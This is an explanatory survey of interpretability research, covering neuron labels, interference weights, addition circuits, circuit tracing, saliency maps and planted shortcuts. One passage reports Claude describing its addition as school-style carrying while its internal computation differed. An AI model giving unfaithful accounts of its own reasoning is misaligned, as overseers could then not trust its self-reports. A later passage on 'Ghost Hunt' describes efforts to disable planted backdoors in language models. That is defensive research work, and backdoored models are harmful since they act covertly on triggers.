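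Writing text that produces record activations is the hardest test to pass with a forced label. The test also goes slightly beyond ordinary text. This matters because the field's founders hoped to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces. A description that works on everyday text might fail in those situations, much as KataGo's evaluations failed on circular groups.

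Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing.

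### What a neuron adds to the output

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the neuron's output instead. Every layer of a transformer adds to each token's list of numbers, known as the *residual stream*. No matter what activates it, a neuron of the kind they studied can add only one fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

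One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both in a question about a password-cracking program and in one about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely next token. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention John.

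In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's finding from outside his company, since Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic and used different models and methods. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Cammarata counted poles and Shone and Dunlap counted occasions when a neuron was active. A neuron that served different purposes on different occasions would not count in their figure as contributing two concepts at once.

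They also examined how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though earlier researchers had taken this spread as a sign that facts are unreadable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, tests practical uses of neurons. Neurons chosen by their labels generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped to audit deliberately altered models. The labels evidently carry information about what the neurons do, but a trained classifier can find information in the activations that the chosen neurons miss.

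### A smaller share of more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed also rose in every other family of *dense* models, which use all their neurons for every token.

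| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one second per label, a person would take more than three days to read the 286,000 neuron labels for a single token. This suggests that even if every label is correct, a full account of a large model has to group neurons in some way, and those groups would need their own tests.

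The study also found a gap in the Goodfire figures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

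The router may also make experts look cleaner than they are. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, the expert's neurons will seem to specialize in numbers, whatever else they might respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team grouped the same tokens by similarity, using a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness in those models came from the sorting. The team hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

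### Interference weights

Even perfectly labeled parts might not explain a model, because we also need to know how the parts affect one another. The natural place to look is the weights between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) identified a difficulty with using the weights this way, which they came to see as central to any general account of a model.

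In the three-feature example, suppose one part of a network writes feature 1 into the two activations, and another part reads feature 2 from them. The effective weight between these parts is $u_2 \cdot u_1 = -0.5$, even if the two features are unrelated. This connection exists only because three directions don't fit into two dimensions without overlapping. It is called an *interference weight* if it is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

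In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic followed up on *Zoom In* and found real interference weights. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The researchers calculated the effective weight between every pair of parts, which they call a *virtual weight*. To get more readable parts, they replaced the layer's neurons with the entries of a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

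The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths through the network contribute to this prediction. One scores "Mrs" highest, another "ely" and the third "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction slightly worse. Somebody who read the weights without testing them might wrongly conclude that the model had learned an obscure rule about "INutions".

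To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths almost always outweigh it.

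A subtler problem is that a large weight may have little effect because another path cancels it, and the weight alone doesn't show whether this has happened. One transcoder entry is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. A second path through the attention layer nearly cancels these weights and leaves a roughly constant contribution, so they are poor evidence that the entry tracks position. For another entry, which responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also the ones that made the most sense.

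Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But writing out every pair of parts had expanded the model to about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights might provide 90% of the total benefit. That would still leave 8 million weights to read, in a model far too small to be useful.

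They suspect that the problem comes more from the parts they chose than from the model, since a different set of parts might need far fewer connections. Several of their transcoder entries were polysemantic, so using neurons without a transcoder might give better results. But even monosemantic neurons would not remove the "utions" weight, because it connects one token directly to another, with no neurons or transcoder entries in between.

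Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, a position that fits both sets of findings. All layers share the residual stream, so it is short of space, whereas each layer has its own neurons. Turner and colleagues' model, for instance, has 1,024 neurons in its single layer but only 256 numbers in the residual stream.

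Superposition in both places would also produce too much noise. Two random directions in a stream of 256 numbers typically overlap by about 1/16. If 64 other features are present at full strength, their overlaps add up to a typical error of 0.5, half the strength of the feature being read. Neurons with a ReLU or a similar activation function can remove some of this noise, but very little if they also mix features. Linsefors's other evidence comes from a method for splitting a network's parameters into separate components. It found fewer active components than neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would lead one to expect more components than neurons.

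### How much of the model an explanation needs

A researcher can show that an X-ray network relies on a hospital's metal markers without explaining the whole model. It is enough to find one neuron that responds to the markers and demonstrate that changing its activation changes the diagnosis. But to show that the network relies on no unintended feature, the researcher would have to account for everything that affects the diagnosis, and the problem could lie in the 2% to 4% of neuron poles that remain unexplained.

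Small error rates also matter more when an explanation has many parts. If 97% of labels are right and a computation uses 100 neurons, the chance that all 100 labels are right is about 5%, assuming independent errors. Many of the errors might be harmless, but researchers would have to test the whole computation to find out, as they have done for narrow tasks such as adding two numbers.

Two of the largest research groups moved away from seeking full explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, after the dispute over neurons had begun. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking models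 down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now concentrates on work that could help within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular cases of unwanted behavior. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less about how they reached an answer.

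## How networks add numbers, and how one says it does

Addition is a good test of whether researchers can explain a whole computation, because anyone can check the answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small network that does *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock work the same way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network's modulus was 113.

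The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorized every training pair but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Addition on a circle

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With a modulus of 7, neighboring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. To add 5 and 4, the method adds 257° and 206° to get 463°, which is a full turn plus 103°. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

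The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number's cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of its point on the circle, and combines them using the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine for 2.

To choose an answer to $a+b$ with modulus $p$, the network gives each candidate $c$ a score based on

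$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to $p-1$ winds around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. These are the scores for 5 + 4 with modulus 7:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
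| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Using two frequencies increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The network used five frequencies for a modulus of 113. With only one, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result.

Nanda and colleagues found these patterns throughout the network. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula that uses only one frequency. They then changed parts of the network to check that it relied on these patterns. The "ten directions" in the table are the patterns of neuron activity that represent the cosine and sine of the sum for each of the five frequencies.

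| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing: its loss is higher than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing everything except those directions makes it slightly better than the original network. These results are much stronger evidence than a set of sensible labels, because they show that the explanation can replace most of the network's parts.

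The explanation also showed that the sudden rise in test accuracy was misleading, because the circular method had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test score hardly moved. The score rose only when the network discarded what it had memorized. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorization does. A preference for small weights therefore favored the general rule here, although it favored the shortcut in the two-feature problem.

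### Equal accuracy, different methods

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but added them by a different method, which the researchers call the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line. With a modulus of 7, the pairs 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2, and their midpoints are on the same line. But the midpoint for 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the center, while the one for 6 and 3 is only 0.22 away, because those points are almost opposite each other. The score for each candidate becomes

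$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The Pizza therefore gives the correct answer a lower score for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4, whereas the Clock gives it the same score for both. Networks can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Both methods reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, so researchers couldn't do what they did with the stars and moons, which was to look for an unusual input on which the two give different answers. They had to look at the scores behind the answers. In one network, when the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in these scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

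Which method a network used depended on its design. The Clock has to multiply numbers, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Networks with weaker attention tended to use the Pizza, and some seemed to combine the two. Many others used neither. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left most of the other methods unexplained.

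These methods may have more in common than they seem to, as the title of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests. A method can also look complicated because researchers are looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply with a modulus seemed to use every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) ordered the numbers by their exponents instead of their size. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 is the remainder of $3^5$ and 4 is the remainder of $3^4$. The network can multiply 5 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 9, which wraps around to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is then the remainder of $3^3 = 27$, which is 6, as it is for 5 × 4 = 20. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the network was again adding on circles with only a few frequencies.

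### A readable stand-in for a language model

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network trained on one task. Language models have far more parts and do many things at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore explained one output token at a time, using a more readable copy of the model. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

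They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, an extended version of the transcoder described earlier, to replace the model's neurons. It has 30 million features, each of which reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. On average, about 235 features are active for each token.

For a particular prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention pattern into the stand-in and add a correction at each layer so that its output matches the original's exactly. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. They show these contributions in a diagram called an *attribution graph*, remove the minor connections, and group similar features by hand.

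The corrections guarantee that the stand-in gives the same answer as the model, so the matching answers are not evidence that the two work the same way. The graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=", the graph showed two main paths working in parallel. One path estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to one for sums ending in 5. Together these point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the estimate can be off by up to about 5 without affecting the answer.

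The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such entries because a feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. If one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs contain the same four numbers. A feature therefore can't pick out the pairs that add to 5 directly from the two numbers, so the model first has to recognize particular combinations.

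To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of groups of features in the model itself. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added final digits of 9 and 9, and left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The experiments support the separation into two paths, but the explanation doesn't predict every result.

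In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the same feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for this one. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorized the answer to 36 + 59.

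### The model's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered with the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph shows a different method. Carrying makes the tens digit depend on the sum of the ones, but in the graph the size estimate comes from a separate path, which kept working when the researchers disrupted the last digit. They found the same kinds of features when they traced how Claude reached 95 in the conversation where they asked it to explain.

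The difference makes sense given how language models learn. When a training text contains "36+59=95", the loss depends on the probability the model gives to "95", so training strengthens whatever internal steps make that answer likely. When a text explains how to add, the loss depends on the probability of the explanation's words. People wrote those explanations, which usually describe carrying. Neither loss compares the explanation with the model's activations. A model that added by any other accurate method would therefore learn to give the same explanation.

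Lindsey and colleagues propose this cause but don't test it by training models on different explanations. The question is also slightly ambiguous, since "how did you get that?" can be a request to justify the answer. Claude's reply is a correct justification, and anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is an unfaithful description of what produced the answer, even though it is plausible.

### Many rules or a few circles

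Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, whose neurons anyone can examine, add and subtract. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes the method as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular range of inputs. For 226 − 68, many of these rules each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

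About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic well. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, though the match had to cover only 60% of the inputs. Accuracy started at 95%. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The rules overlap, so losing one type doesn't usually remove all support for the correct answer.

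Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so the errors were not caused by a shortage of rules. A written addition procedure would not fail in this way. However, these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

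Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more orderly method in three similar models. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, the models represent numbers as spirals made up of several frequencies and add them with a version of the Clock. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues then asked whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the same method for questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

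Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not count around a clock with twelve positions, although it does arrange the months in a circle when it reads them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same work for general readers, explains that the model represents each number by its position on several circles.

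| Size of circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These circles determine only that the answer ends in 4. Larger circles, with sizes up to 100, separate 14 from 24. This resembles the two paths in Claude, where one determined the answer's last digit and the other its approximate size.

The best evidence comes from moving activations between questions. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from the month question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which a twelve-position clock would have treated as the same because both correspond to September. Someone who found the circle of months with a probe would therefore have correctly identified something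 the model represents, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model uses it to add.

The mechanism also helps explain the model's mistakes. The model answered 82% of month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most errors came when the answer fell in the following year. In one test, the researchers copied activations from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, and the copied activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

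Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The researchers could change the answer by moving numbers around the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to about ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls its account compelling but incomplete.

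The rules and the circles may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for every fifth number can count as a narrow rule or as part of a circle of size five. The descriptions differ over how organized the computation is. In Feucht and colleagues' account, neurons for the same circle combine to point to the correct position, which is more organized than a collection of separate rules. Ameisen and colleagues also found connected steps in Claude and suggest the phrase "graph of heuristics". But some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit on these circles, so the circles probably don't explain everything.

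### What circuit tracing leaves out

Features for addition are unusually easy to interpret because researchers can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabeled several features when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like harmful requests, where nobody can list every possible input.

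The stand-in also misses part of the computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 22%. The researchers tested a similar stand-in for a smaller model, without corrections, on text where the model had predicted the next token correctly but without high confidence. The stand-in predicted the same token only half the time. Corrections fill these gaps in a graph without explaining them, so they can hide an important step. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling, the graph at that point consisted almost entirely of corrections and didn't show why the model refused.

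Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the model correctly chose B, 1945. In the graph, this answer came from a feature for text that follows "(B)", but the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the stand-in and the model to test whether the two work the same way. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar in the layers after that.

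Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter. An experienced researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so at two hours per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, even if every graph were readable.

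## Shortcuts planted on purpose to test inspection tools

Tools for inspecting models are hard to grade because nobody has a list of all the features that an ordinary trained model relies on. If a tool finds no shortcut, the model may not have one, or the tool may have missed it. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts by training a model to rely on a cue of their choice, then test whether a tool, or a person using it, can find that cue.

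### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

The best-known success of these tools was finding a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses very accurately. The researchers made heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each model's predictions. For some pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag.

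About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and were used in a competition, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that its organizers and participants overlooked the tags for many years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence fell sharply, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

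The network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps. In one group of airplane pictures, the network was relying on the border, which was padding the researchers had added because the network accepts only square images. For airplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

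These discoveries show that heatmaps can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. They don't show how many other shortcuts the heatmaps missed.

### How a saliency map is computed

A heatmap of this kind is a *saliency map*, which gives each pixel a number for its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for a class changes as the pixel changes. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the loss changes with each parameter. Another version multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.

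Suppose a horse detector has only two inputs, one for the tag and one for the horse's body, and its score is $2x_{\text{tag}} + 0.5x_{\text{body}}$.

| Picture | Inputs (tag, body) | Score | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 1, 2 | 3 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| Horse without a tag | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

Gradient × input attributes two of the three points to the tag in the tagged picture, but doesn't reveal the shortcut in the untagged one. The plain gradient shows the tag's weight in both rows, but only because this model is a weighted sum. In a network with ReLUs, the gradient also depends on the picture.

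Lapuschkin and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the score back through the model. The method divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score. In the two-input example, this gives the same result as gradient × input.

### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map that explains what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several networks, including one trained to recognize everyday objects. They replaced that network's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals.

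The gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the ReLUs, did not change. Gradient × input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages, but their pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original.

The table above helps explain why the outline survives. Gradient × input gives an input of zero a value of zero whatever the weights are, so on a picture of a white digit against a black background, it can highlight only the digit.

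The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no trained model. So a person who expects a network to look at the bird may take a picture of the bird's edges as confirmation.

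*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the task. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. The original test may therefore have been too harsh on this method, but both studies suggest that a picture with one obvious object is a poor test of a saliency map.

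### Tags, stripes and blur

Planting a cue tests whether the map can reveal something less obvious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

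To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of those images to the cue's class, they counted it as relying on the cue. For a normal model, this figure had to be below 10% for every cue.

The researchers then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays with a tag:

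| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model ignored it. Someone who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that it affected the answer. No map reliably identified the blurred background.

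To imitate a user who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers compared the two models' maps on images without it. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed. But a person inspecting one model has no normal copy to compare it with, and wouldn't know that a difference meant a shortcut.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only one group had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

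| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw a saliency map or concept test were more cautious about the shortcut model, but their median rating was 3, meaning they were undecided rather than ready to reject it. The median fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and the concept test. This test measures how much a class depends on a property the user names, so it can confirm a shortcut only if the user already suspects it.

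*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But the information in an explanation helps only if the reader can recognize what it means.

### Why a readable property may not be used

Probes have a different weakness. A probe can read a property that the model does not use, as with the X-ray models. Suppose two horse detectors have the same two neurons in their last layer. Neuron $a$ is 1 if the picture contains a horse's body, neuron $b$ is 1 if it contains a tag, and each is otherwise 0. One detector computes $3a$ and the other computes $a + 2b$. Each answers "horse" if its result is above 1.5.

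A probe can read the tag from $b$ with 100% accuracy in both models, although only the second uses it. Ablating $b$ by setting it to zero distinguishes the models. This never changes the first model's result, but for a tagged horse it lowers the second model's from 3 to 1, so the second model no longer answers "horse". Adding a tag to a picture of a car also distinguishes them, because the first model's result stays at 0 and the second's rises to 2.

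Ablation can also mislead. If a network stores the tag in two neurons and uses whichever is larger, switching off one of them has no effect. Switching off neurons can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so a changed answer may result from general damage. Switching off random neurons for comparison helps to rule this out.

Changing the input doesn't require access to the model's activations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that people exposed the original Clever Hans this way, because the horse couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. But it is difficult to change only the suspected cue, which is why the study that erased polyps from medical images needed control edits.

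Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off *backdoors* in 16 language models. Backdoors are planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such behavior, then pushed the models' activations along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The result shows that a direction useful for detecting a behavior may be useless for controlling it, though the models may still use the probe's direction, since a different kind of push might have worked.

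### Proposing shortcuts and then checking them

Changing the input is a strong test, but someone has to think of the cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for models that classify text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can find every matching example.

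The program keeps a pattern if it is statistically linked to a label and the link also holds in a separate part of the data. It then checks whether the classifier favors that label on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. GPT-4o edits examples to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the linked label, the program counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

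Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from which BERT had learned the shared-words rule. The program selected ten patterns, including three versions of that rule. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but confirmed only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times as high when it was present. So a strong correlation in the training data is not enough to show that a model uses it.

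On two collections of film reviews, the program confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, which were mostly words that express an opinion. The edits had to preserve the opinion, so the new wording presumably gave the classifier the same information. This is a useful check that the method doesn't confirm everything, although it covered only one model and one training run.

The program's findings also helped reduce reliance on the shortcuts. The best of several retraining methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 percentage points to 65.0%. That is far below the nearly perfect score BERT reached when its training data included HANS-like pairs.

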